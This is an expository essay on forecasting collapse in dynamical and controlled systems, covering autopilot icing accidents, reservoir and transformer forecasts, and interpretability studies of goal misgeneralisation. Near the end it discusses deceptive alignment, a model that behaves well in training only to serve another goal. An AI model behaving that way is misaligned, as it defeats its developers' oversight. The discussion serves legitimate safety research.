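At every point the program linearises the equations and calculates the eigenvalues, whose real parts are the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink. A single real eigenvalue reaching zero marks a fold or a branch point, where two curves of resting states meet. If the real part of a complex pair reaches zero, the point is a Hopf bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation are indirect measures of the same recovery rates.

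*Nonlinear Dynamics of Aircraft Controller Characteristics Outside the Standard Flight Envelope* (Gill, Lowenberg and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a complete closed loop. The plant was NASA's Generic Transport Model, a simulation of a small remotely piloted aircraft with an airliner's proportions. NASA developed it from wind-tunnel and flight tests that included angles of attack beyond the stall. The controller was linear and tuned for level flight at an angle of attack of 4.28 degrees. Gill and colleagues varied the commanded angle from 0 to 30 degrees and computed what the closed loop would do in the long run.

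The controller worked far beyond its design point, except for a small oscillation in the stall region, which starts at a Hopf bifurcation at a commanded angle of 12 degrees and disappears at 12.7 degrees. From about 20 to 21 degrees, further Hopf bifurcations lead to large oscillations in which the elevator or ailerons reach their limits. The analysis also found turning flight, in which the elevator can no longer produce the commanded angle from 23 degrees upward.

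This result illustrates why interpreting a warning sign requires a model. An engineer who slowly raised the command would see recovery slow down as the command neared 12 degrees. This would correctly warn of an oscillation, but one that Gill and colleagues do not consider dangerous. The computed diagram shows both this oscillation and the large ones that appear about 8 degrees after it fades. Without the diagram, an engineer who saw the first oscillation fade at 12.7 degrees and concluded that the danger was over would be surprised by the large ones.

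It also shows how feedback changes the motion the aircraft settles into. An earlier analysis by Gill and colleagues found steep spirals and spins in the aircraft without a controller. Adding the controller replaced a tight spiral of radius 11.6 metres with a gentle descending turn of radius about 121 metres.

Near the stall, a small change in speed can sharply change how an aircraft behaves. In *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues started the same model aircraft in a steady turn at three speeds and held its controls fixed. At 90 feet per second it settled into the turn. At 87 it began to swing violently within 20 seconds, mostly in roll, and at 85, about the stall speed, it fell into a steep and erratic descent. They link the stall to a fold or similar bifurcation of the aircraft's equilibrium states, and show that the ability to regulate the aircraft declines as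 it nears the bifurcation. At the bifurcation, no smooth feedback rule can regulate it.

They distinguish this limit from one set by the strength of the controls. An aircraft may be within its permitted range of speeds and angles even though no available command can keep it within that range. The saturated loop would be in such a state at 5.5 if its permitted range ran from −6 to 6.

Computed thresholds are only as accurate as the equations, which are least certain past the stall. Gill and colleagues note that models covering such conditions do not generally exist for civil aircraft. Continuation also assumes that commands change slowly and that the equations are smooth. The researchers smoothed the corners in the equations where the control surfaces reach their limits, which makes the calculation possible but slightly alters the behaviour near those limits. An engineer could analyse a neural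 controller with smooth units in much the same way, since the program needs only the closed-loop equations and their derivatives.

### Feedback can hide the decline

The better a controller keeps the output steady, the less we can learn about the plant from that output. Suppose the drifting loop had a gain of 1.2 instead of 0.7. As a rises from 1.2 to 1.6, the variance would increase only from 1.00 to 1.19 times s², while the safe boundary would shrink from 5 to 1.67, as before. The autocorrelation would still rise, from 0 to 0.4.

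An adaptive controller can remove that sign as well. If it raises its gain as a rises so that each step halves the state, the output's variance and autocorrelation stay constant throughout the drift. Only the command changes, with its variance growing to about two and a half times its original value. The X-15's control system adjusted its gain for a similar purpose.

Many autopilots also add up past errors until the output is exactly on target. Against a steady push d, such a controller would hold the saturated loop at zero by commanding −d, until d exceeded 1, the strongest available command. Someone watching the command would see the margin shrink as d grew toward 1, even though the output stayed at zero.

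Accidents in icing conditions show that this can matter in practice. On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer EMB-120, a propeller-driven airliner, was approaching Detroit on autopilot while ice was probably gathering on its wings. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes the last moments from the flight recorder. As the aircraft's left bank passed 23 degrees in a turn, the autopilot moved the control wheel to the right to correct it, but the bank kept growing. Beyond 45 degrees, at 146 knots, the stall warning activated and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled rapidly to 140 degrees and crashed, killing all 29 people on board.

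The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Comair Findings* conclude that the pilots might not have perceived the gradual loss of performance because the autopilot was flying. Flying by hand, they would likely have felt the growing force needed on the wheel and increased their speed or otherwise changed the flight situation. The stall warning also did not help enough, because its designers had not accounted for ice on the wing.

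This is good evidence that feedback can hide a decline from the people supervising it, though it is a matter of judgement what the crew would have noticed if they had been flying by hand. The investigators did not consider the autopilot the main cause, and gave the probable cause as inadequate certification standards, deicing procedures and minimum airspeeds for icing. The decline also left a trace in the flight recorder, which stored the movement of the control wheel.

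In a similar case in March 2001, the autopilot of another EMB-120 kept trimming the nose up as ice slowed the aircraft, then suddenly disconnected, according to AIN's *icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009). The aircraft dropped from 17,000 to 10,000 feet before the pilots regained control. The autopilot had in effect kept following the rule "if sinking, raise the nose" as the aircraft approached the point where that rule stops working. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) reports that the FAA had already required the Mitsubishi MU-2 to have a device that disconnects the autopilot before it can trim the aircraft into a stall.

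Disconnecting the autopilot early lets the pilot feel a decline that it would otherwise hide. The handbook of the Cessna 208B, a small cargo and passenger aircraft, requires pilots in icing to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes and check whether the aircraft stays in trim. The NTSB's *Flying in Icing Conditions?* describes a pilot in Alaska who did not do so. The aircraft slowed to below 100 knots, under the 130-knot minimum for icing, then banked abruptly and spiralled down before the pilot recovered it.

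The check works on a Cessna because the plane flies acceptably for a while without its autopilot. In the hypersonic vehicle that Shekhawat and Sinha studied, a deviation in pitch would double about every 0.4 seconds with the controls fixed, so nobody could safely switch the controller off to check the vehicle's condition. An engineer would have to keep the controller on, add small known changes to its commands and infer the vehicle's condition from the response, while also recording how much of each actuator's range remained.

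## Forecasting a collapse from data recorded before it

Numerical continuation needs the system's equations. If nobody knows them, a modeller can fit a model to recordings from a few safe settings and use it to predict what the system would do beyond the threshold. No recording includes the collapse, so the model has to extrapolate. Fitted models often fail at this, but one kind of network has located the threshold accurately on several simulated systems.

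### How safe recordings can reveal a threshold

Suppose that the size of a population, x, follows

x → gx(1 − x),

where g is a growth factor. At g = 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9, x fluctuates chaotically and never settles. The next value is highest when x = 0.5, where it equals g/4. If x ever exceeds 1, the next value is negative and x then runs away towards minus infinity, which stands for collapse.

The highest values in long recordings at these three settings are about 0.925, 0.95 and 0.975. They rise by 0.025 each time, so the peak should reach 1 at g = 4, the true threshold. At g = 4.01, x fluctuates much as before for about 30 steps on average, until it lands so close to 0.5 that the next value exceeds 1. Such a threshold is called a crisis, and the fluctuation before the collapse is called transient chaos. The population has no stable resting state below the threshold, so critical slowing down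 around such a state cannot give a warning.

The forecast still assumes that the curve keeps its form. At g = 3.9, x stays between 0.095 and 0.975, so the recordings do not show what happens above x = 1.

### Reservoir computers with a parameter input

Lim, Giorgini and colleagues had used reservoir computers to predict individual transitions several time steps ahead, in *Predicting Critical Transitions in Multiscale Dynamical Systems Using Reservoir Computing* (2019). Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, added an input for the parameter that drives the system towards collapse. Their network has an internal state h, a list of up to about a thousand numbers, which changes at each step according to

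h → (1 − α)h + α tanh(Ah + Bx + c(p + p₀)).

Here x is the observed state of the system and p is the parameter. The matrices A and B and the vector c hold the fixed random connections. The constant α sets how quickly h changes, and p₀ shifts the parameter. The network predicts the next x as Wh, where W is the trained output layer. Training finds W with a single linear least-squares fit that penalizes large weights.

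The modeller trains the network on recordings made at a few safe values of p. To make a forecast, the modeller sets p to a new value, feeds each prediction back in as the next x, and observes whether the predicted x keeps fluctuating or collapses.

One test system was a simulated food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator. The predator dies out if K, the amount of the resource that the environment can support, exceeds 0.99976. Kong and colleagues trained 500 reservoirs at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The predicted thresholds averaged 0.9997, with a spread of 0.0004. Just past the threshold, the reservoirs predicted that the chain would survive for an average of 1,350 time units, and the true average was 1,330.

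For the Ikeda map, which describes a laser pulse in an optical cavity, the predicted threshold averaged 1.00 with a spread of 0.01, and the true threshold was 1.0027. That spread is almost a third of the distance from the last training value, 0.97, to the true threshold. Kong and colleagues warn that a single reservoir can be far off even when the average of many is accurate, and that the error grows as the training values get farther from the threshold.

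### Reservoirs compared with transformers

Researchers have proposed transformers, the networks behind most language models, as general forecasters of dynamical systems. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) gave transformers the same task as reservoirs. For each of three systems, they trained 50 networks of each type and started each network from 20 different stretches of data, giving 1,000 simulations per network type for each system. They then raised the parameter step by step from just above the true threshold until the network predicted a collapse or the search range ended.

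The table gives the share of simulations that predicted a collapse and the average parameter value at which they predicted it. It includes a fourth system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a flame front that varies in space as well as time.

| System | Training values | True threshold | Reservoirs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 100%, at 0.99986 | 38%, at 1.150 |
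| Power grid | 2.98968, 2.98973, 2.98978 | 2.98983 | 100%, at 2.98983 | 0.1%, at 3.026 |
| Ikeda map | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 100%, at 1.0073 | 0% |
| Flame front | 196, 197, 198 | 200.04 | 94%, at 200.16 | 30%, at 200.33 |

In the food chain, the transformers that predicted a collapse put it about 16 times as far beyond the last training value as it really was. The 38 per cent figure is generous because the search range was wider for transformers. Zhai and colleagues write that transformers never predicted a collapse, which contradicts their table of results. They may have meant only the tests at a single value just past the threshold, where the transformers' predictions kept fluctuating.

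Zhai and colleagues also trained the transformers at 21 to 31 safe parameter values instead of three, and tried versions with 0.7 to 15 million trainable parameters. Neither change helped significantly, so a lack of data does not fully explain the transformers' failure. The reservoirs had about a thousand trainable parameters, and training one on the food chain took less than a second.

### Why the reservoirs did better

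Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the networks. A reservoir has an internal state that evolves by a fixed rule, so it is itself a dynamical system. Training makes its motion resemble that of the food chain, and changing p shifts this motion smoothly. When p passes the threshold, the reservoir's chaotic motion can break down as the food chain's does. A transformer calculates the next value from at most 512 preceding ones. According to Zhai and colleagues, it can learn to continue recent patterns without learning what keeps them stable, and may use p only to adjust their size or frequency.

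This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. In the Ikeda map, the next state depends only on the present state and the parameter, so a function without memory could reproduce the collapse exactly. The lack of an internal state therefore cannot by itself explain why no transformer predicted the collapse. A transformer that reads its own outputs is also a dynamical system, whose state is the window of recent values.

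The transformers and reservoirs also differed in accuracy and tuning. Even at the training values, the transformers' errors were about 4 to 13 times as large as the reservoirs'. In the population example, collapse at g = 4.01 begins only when x lands within 0.025 of 0.5, and a model with errors of that size could miss it. The researchers used an automatic search to tune the reservoir's settings for each system, but used one set of transformer settings for all three low-dimensional systems. Testing a recurrent network trained in the same way as the transformers would help separate the effect of the internal state from the effects of accuracy and tuning.

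The task was also easier than most that an engineer would face. The first three systems have two to four state variables, and their thresholds lay only about half the width of the training range beyond the last training value. The reservoirs did slightly worse on the flame front, which has many more state variables and a threshold a full training width away.

The test also does not measure false alarms. Because the search began above the true threshold, a reservoir that also predicted collapse at safe values would still have counted as correct. Kong and colleagues' spread of 0.0004 around an average of 0.9997 suggests that some reservoirs place the threshold too low.

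The networks also received the exact value of the parameter, which stayed constant during each recording. The crew of an aircraft gathering ice would not know the equivalent value. The test did not cover collapses caused by a fast change in the parameter. *Position* (2026), which argues for a dynamical-systems approach to forecasting, reports no known attempt to reproduce this kind of tipping with a model that reconstructs the system's dynamics.

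### Classifiers trained on many kinds of transition

Another approach is to train a classifier network on thousands of simulated transitions and then apply it to a system that was not in its training data. The classifier checks the data for patterns that tend to precede a transition, without simulating the system.

In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024) trained a network to use a record of the state and the parameter to estimate the parameter value at which a transition will occur. The network learns how the recovery rate depends on the parameter and predicts where that rate will reach zero. This relation differs between types of bifurcation, so covering a new type requires adding simulations of it to the training data.

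Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, instead trained a transformer, TipPFN, that can use examples supplied by the user. Its training data were about a million synthetic tasks in which a simple system approaching a bifurcation drives a larger random one. TipPFN estimates how much of the distance to the bifurcation remains. Along with the new recording, the user can supply up to a few complete recordings of the same system, which TipPFN uses without further training. This is called in-context learning.

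Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a recording that is approaching a transition above one that is not, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 15 datasets, TipPFN averaged 0.86 with two example recordings, 0.77 with one and 0.68 with none. The best of three earlier classifiers averaged 0.61, and a rising trend in variance averaged 0.57.

This comparison favours TipPFN. The earlier classifiers need at least 500 measurements, but the test records had at most 128, so the researchers had to stretch or pad the records. The earlier classifiers also received only one variable. On a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation approaching a bifurcation, the variance trend scored 0.93, nearly as high as TipPFN's best score of 0.94.

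TipPFN's training included no transitions caused by a fast change in conditions. Without examples, it scored 0.26 and 0.31 on two of the four systems with such transitions, meaning it usually ranked the dangerous record as the safer one. With two examples, it scored 0.91 and 0.70. On data from a noisy thermoacoustic experiment, in which heat drives sound waves, TipPFN scored about 0.52 however many examples it received in the main comparison.

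The examples can include a recording that ended in a transition, but an engineer who has one is no longer forecasting only from data recorded before a collapse. Simulated examples may be a substitute. They worked even better than real ones for laboratory populations of water fleas heading for extinction. However, producing them requires a model of the system.

Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, tested how well classifiers transfer between systems that form patterns in space. They used two models of dryland vegetation turning to desert, one of them adapted from physics, and a standard model of a magnet. The classifiers were very accurate on the system they were trained on, but some did no better than guessing on other systems.

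Classifiers trained on the first vegetation model worked well on the one adapted from physics, but classifiers trained on the latter worked poorly on the first. Dylewsky and colleagues suggest that both models show the same warning signs, but that the signs are stronger in the model adapted from physics, so a classifier trained on it would overlook the weaker ones. They therefore recommend including systems with weak or brief signs in training.

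The classifiers also gave less warning on unfamiliar systems, where predictions made more than about 200 time steps before the transition were no better than chance. On familiar systems, predictions were useful much earlier. The classifiers could often tell whether a transition would be abrupt or gradual in a familiar system, but not reliably in an unfamiliar one. An engineer using such a classifier on a new machine might learn that a change was coming but not whether it would resemble a stall or a slow loss of performance.

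### When a fitted model counts as mechanistic

*Digital twins of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2023) requires that a digital twin, a model meant to stand in for a particular system, at least produce the same bifurcations as that system. A reservoir that finds the food chain's threshold meets this requirement for K. It has learned more than a classifier has, because it can also predict how long the chain survives beyond the threshold.

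But the reservoir's connections are random, and none of them represents part of the food chain, such as a predator eating a consumer. Someone with the food-chain equations can lower the predator's feeding rate and calculate the new threshold. The reservoir has no input for that rate, so it cannot predict the new threshold without new data. Kong and colleagues compare it to a regression between the system's behaviour and the parameter.

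Researchers can, however, explain the trained reservoir mechanistically. *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024) uses dynamical systems theory to explain how a reservoir predicts a transition. *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (2025) does this for crises by finding the resting states of the trained network. Such an analysis explains how the network produces its forecast, but it does not describe the food chain's mechanism.

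We would have more reason to call a fitted model mechanistic if its parts corresponded to parts of the system, and if altering a part of the model correctly predicted the effect of a change to the system that was absent from training. The unobserved-basin theorem is a reason to require such a test, since a model can match all the recordings and still be wrong elsewhere.

### Closed loops

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of this kind for a closed loop with a learned controller. The closest tests use controllers that engineers designed, and most of these tests look for warning signs instead of simulating the collapse.

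In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model predictive controller balanced a simulated pole on a cart while the researchers strengthened the force that tips the pole over. Doubling this force hardly changed the average error in the pole's angle, but it raised the autocorrelation of the motor force from 0.74 to 0.79. The autocorrelation reached 0.83 at two and a half times the original tipping force. At three times the original tipping force, the pole fell in 98 per cent of runs.

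The same signal appears in real flight, though less clearly. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew a four-rotor drone 247 times with intact or damaged propellers. The estimated probability that autocorrelation was higher than in undamaged flights was 59 per cent for flights with 10 per cent blade damage and 76 per cent for flights with 15 per cent damage. The drone consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage. The researchers caution that the indicator does not show how close the drone is to this threshold.

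Fitted networks have done worse on real drones than an alarm based on autocorrelation. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) compared the alarm with four types of recurrent network in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, using 49 flights that ended in loss of control. The alarm correctly detected 48 and gave one false alarm before the dangerous manoeuvre began. The networks detected between 17 and 43, and each gave at least six such false alarms. The alarm's average warning was 0.44 seconds.

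A version of the alarm that used no data from actual losses of control also detected all eight uncontrolled climbs on two other drones. Its forecasts of when control would be lost were much less accurate, with average errors of about 0.7 seconds on one drone and 3.1 seconds on the other.

*Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) is the closest case with a learned controller. It uses a fitted neural model as a feedback controller near tipping points. In one of its systems, the training data extended slightly beyond the tipping points, so the model did not have to forecast them only from data recorded before them.

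A good controller may make such a forecast harder because it keeps the plant close to its target, whereas a chaotic food chain moves through many different states. In the loop with a limited actuator, small disturbances at growth factors of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 would almost never drive the command to its limit. A model fitted to those recordings would learn x → (a − 0.7)x and predict a loss of stability at a = 1.7. The real loop would probably fail at a lower growth factor. At a = 1.65 the safe boundary is only 1.54, and disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.2 produce typical fluctuations of about 0.64, so a larger fluctuation would soon carry the state across the boundary. To record the effect of the actuator's limit, an engineer would have to push the plant further from its target at each safe setting.

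## Models of what the controller itself computes, and switches triggered by a cue

Two controllers can act identically on the same plant throughout training and then act differently in new conditions. A model of the plant cannot predict this, because the difference is in the controllers' networks.

### Goals that fit the same training

The CoinRun agent described earlier ran to the right-hand end of the level even when the coin was no longer there. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but uses them for something other than what the reward measured. A goal here is a description that predicts what the agent does, and it need not correspond to anything explicit in the network.

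At least three goals fit the training levels equally well: reaching the coin, reaching the wall behind it, and moving right. The runs with a moved coin are evidence against the first. To distinguish between the other two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. A prediction that treated the wall as the agent's goal would have been right in every ordinary level but wrong when the wall was permeable.

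One output of the agent's network chooses actions, and the other, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the critic's estimates guide changes in how the agent chooses actions. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The two outputs had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they share most of the network.

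Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one that has broken down. It compares the probability of the observed path under two mixtures. The first averages over many possible goals and assumes that the agent mostly heads for one of them. The second averages over simple fixed rules that link the agent's situation to its next step. A low-reward path counts as goal misgeneralisation if it is more probable under the first mixture. On artificial paths in a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that the agent was goal-directed when the paths led to the goal's former location, and 0.07 when they wandered until they met a memorised route. The test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

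Developers can reduce the ambiguity by changing the training levels. When the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of them, the agent collected moved coins far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The variation needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze, it kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

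The success rate alone would have been weak evidence of the agent's goal. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, because running to the right often leads through the coin. The remaining difference may be due only to skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward function is also not enough to predict what an agent will pursue outside training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. An engineer who thought of the target as a line would have predicted the opposite, and could not have found the error by examining the reward function.

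### What an internal model has to predict

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's outputs through its weights and activations (the numbers that its units produce for a given input). Their methods could distinguish between two possible goals if the goals require different calculations and the difference is visible on familiar inputs. For the CoinRun agent, an analyst could search for units that respond to the coin's position, then alter them and see whether the agent changes course. If the coin's position never affects the agent's actions, the agent cannot be heading for the coin.

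An internal explanation can be reproducible without ruling out the alternatives. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a machine-translation system that may use professions as a proxy for gender or may represent gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, but they predict different behavior on unfamiliar data. Only testing those predictions can show which explanation justifies an intervention.

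### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

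The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training corner and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. A regression on three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome in held-out mazes with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese. The agent's choice therefore depends on the layout, and neither "goes to the cheese" nor "goes to the corner" describes it. The regression is a data-fitted rule that uses nothing from inside the network, and it required thousands of runs outside the training regime.

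They then looked at the activations about halfway through the network, where 128 channels each hold a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that works as a coarse map of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with positive activations at the cheese's position.

If these channels carry only the cheese's position to the rest of the network, replacing their activations with those from another maze should change the agent's behaviour only if the cheese is in a different place in that maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most probable action at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the position differed and in 11 per cent when it was the same. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

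In one intervention, setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues measured this control by averaging the probability of each correct step along the direct path to a chosen square. In small mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 2.6 per cent of the time, though it might still reach the square after a detour. Moving the real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also locates the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

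The researchers also recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. When they subtracted this difference from the agent's activations, the agent became much less likely to choose the path to the cheese. Adding it had no effect, which would be surprising if the agent had an adjustable attraction to cheese.

These experiments are strong evidence that the network represents the cheese's position and uses it, but weaker evidence that an analyst could have predicted the agent's behaviour from its internals, because the researchers already knew that the agent chose between the cheese and the corner. They would also have found it harder to distinguish a representation of the cheese from one of the corner in the training mazes, where the cheese was always in the corner.

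### Forecasting a rule from familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested such a forecast. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training strings perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `))`. The test strings, such as `)(()`, have equal numbers of each bracket but are not nested, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

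All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule exactly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. In some cases, changing only the random seed altered how often a network followed the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

Another 18 networks accepted every test string that began with an opening bracket, which neither rule would predict. They cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the shortcut early in training, and that later training suppressed it on familiar strings but not on others.

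To predict which rule a network would follow, they examined its attention heads. An attention head assigns each symbol in the string a weight, which determines how much information from that symbol reaches the next stage of the calculation. Some heads consistently gave either more or less weight to positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones than to all other positions. The counting rule does not use this distinction, so a head that makes it suggests that the network has learned nesting.

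Li and colleagues flagged every network in which at least one head made the distinction on at least 80 per cent of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of the flagged ones rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the networks that rejected most of the test strings, 68 per cent were flagged.

The 96 per cent probably makes the method look better than it is. Only 2 per cent of the two-layer networks leaned clearly towards counting, so predicting "nesting" for every two-layer network might also have done well. But the association also held among three-layer networks, whose behaviour varied greatly, and the attention patterns improved on predictions made from the training settings alone.

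In a second task, 79 networks turned English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is "will" in "The unicorn that can sing will dance". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can". Both rules fit the training sentences. Networks were flagged as likely to follow the correct rule if they had an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary. Of the flagged networks, 76 per cent followed the correct rule, and 85 per cent of all the networks that followed it had been flagged.

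### A sign that predicts without causing

A head that predicts the nesting rule may not help to carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a network to give equal weight to all the symbols. In networks with heads that always favoured the violating positions, this change reduced use of the nesting rule on the test strings, so those heads appear to support the rule. In networks with heads whose preference depends on how the string ends, the same change increased use of the rule, so those heads appear to work against it, even though they predicted it about equally well. In the English task, disabling the predictive heads made almost no difference.

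The internal sign is therefore closer to a symptom than to a part of the mechanism. Like a symptom, it can be used for diagnosis even when its cause is unknown, but this requires records from many cases. Li and colleagues could measure how reliable the sign was because they had a large population of networks that they had already tested on unfamiliar strings. A developer with only one expensive controller can't measure reliability this way.

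If disabling a component changes nothing in ordinary tests, this is weak evidence that the component is unimportant elsewhere. Equalising the attention weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had substantial effects on the test strings. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A network may have backup calculations that compensate on familiar inputs but fail on others.

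Other evidence favours causal analysis. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues on language models, in which features that caused a model's answers on familiar inputs predicted its errors on unfamiliar ones better than non-causal features did. Which kind of evidence is more reliable may depend on the network and the task.

### Reasoning from a mechanism that is probably wrong

The bracket networks illustrate a general argument for modelling structure. Networks that give the same outputs in training can calculate them in different ways, and those calculations give different outputs outside the training regime. For example, one steering network might follow the lane markings and another the kerb. They behave identically wherever a road has both, but differ on a road without a kerb. A rough description of what each network uses is enough to tell them apart, but a record of their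 behaviour on ordinary roads is not.

For large networks, nobody has a complete description of this kind. Analysts can still sketch several mechanisms that would produce the same training behaviour and estimate which one training is most likely to produce. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, considers a model that has the intended goal built in, one that defers to a representation of what its developers want, and one that has another goal but behaves well in training because this serves that goal. All three would score equally well, so Hubinger compares them by properties such as simplicity.

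Any such sketch is probably wrong in its details, but it can still be useful because it makes definite predictions for conditions where recorded behaviour is no guide. Comparing rival sketches also shows which test would distinguish between them. A sketch's explicit assumptions show where to distrust it, as the assumptions of thin-aerofoil theory did.

Existing experiments give reasons for caution. The maze agent did not consistently pursue either of the two obvious goals. In the bracket task, a researcher listing plausible mechanisms would probably have left out the shortcut that 18 networks used. Simplicity is also a poor guide if its effect depends on the training settings. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favoured the counting rule in networks with one or three layers but the nesting rule in those with two.

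A wrong mechanism may be worse than none. The physical models of the tokamak plasma, for example, predicted less accurately than the assumption that nothing would change. This is a good reason to test a sketch of the mechanism before trusting it, but researchers can still use the sketch to choose the tests.

### Predicting an agent's return under a changed interface

A controller can also fail because its observations arrive in a different format. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, studied a small language model that carries out web tasks from the MiniWoB++ collection, such as ticking the right checkboxes. They trained the model under one harness, the software that presents the task to the model and executes its choices, then changed only how the task was presented. The available actions, their effects and the best decision in every state stayed the same.

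| Presentation | States with a changed first choice | Mismatch | Return | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 0.023 | 0.415 | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 0.148 | 0.289 | 57.1% |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0% | 0.130 | 0.308 | 68.2% |
| Order of fields reversed | 52.0% | 0.484 | −0.046 | 19.2% |

The return is the expected reward for completing the task, minus a penalty for departing from the original, untrained model's choices. Let π, π₀ and π* be the probabilities that the trained model, the original model and the best possible controller, respectively, give to an action. The penalty on each decision is 0.1 log(π/π₀), and rewards and penalties are discounted by 5 per cent with each further decision.

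Let Q be the value of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards, and V the value of acting optimally from the start. The best controller satisfies Q − V = 0.1 log(π*/π₀). If the trained model makes one decision and the best controller makes the rest, the expected value is therefore

V + 0.1 × average of [log(π*/π₀) − log(π/π₀)] = V − 0.1 × average of log(π/π*),

where the average is over the actions that the trained model chooses. The last average, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two controllers choose alike. Adding up this loss over the states that the trained model visits, with later ones discounted, gives the mismatch, and

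return = ceiling − mismatch.

The ceiling is the best return any controller can reach under the harness. Mismatch and return add up to about 0.438 in every row of the table because the presentation does not affect the ceiling.

Mu and colleagues used this equation to predict how the return would change in 72 comparisons. They took two trained versions of the model, varied how reliably clicks worked or the penalty for a click, and combined these settings with three presentations. They saved all the predictions before calculating the true returns. They counted changes smaller than 0.01 as neutral, and correctly classified 71 of the 72 changes as harmful, neutral or beneficial.

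The result is less of a forecast than it sounds, because much was known in advance. A solver supplied the ceiling and the best controller's action probabilities for each new configuration. The predictor also received up to 1,024 samples per state of the trained model's own choices in that configuration. It therefore had to predict only how much the model's responses to reversed fields would reduce performance, not the responses themselves. The settings for clicks also lay between those used to calibrate the method.

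Running the model in each configuration and estimating its return was about as accurate as using the equation, with a typical error of 0.0024 against the equation's 0.0023. The equation did better for small differences between versions of the model during further training, where its error was about a tenth as large. The study did not examine the network's internals.

In the same study, Mu and colleagues came closer to forecasting something unobserved when they predicted how much the model would gain from further training under a different harness. They assumed this training would reduce the mismatch to the level of a model trained under that harness from the start. They recorded predictions for eight changes of harness before the training and got the sign of the gain right each time.

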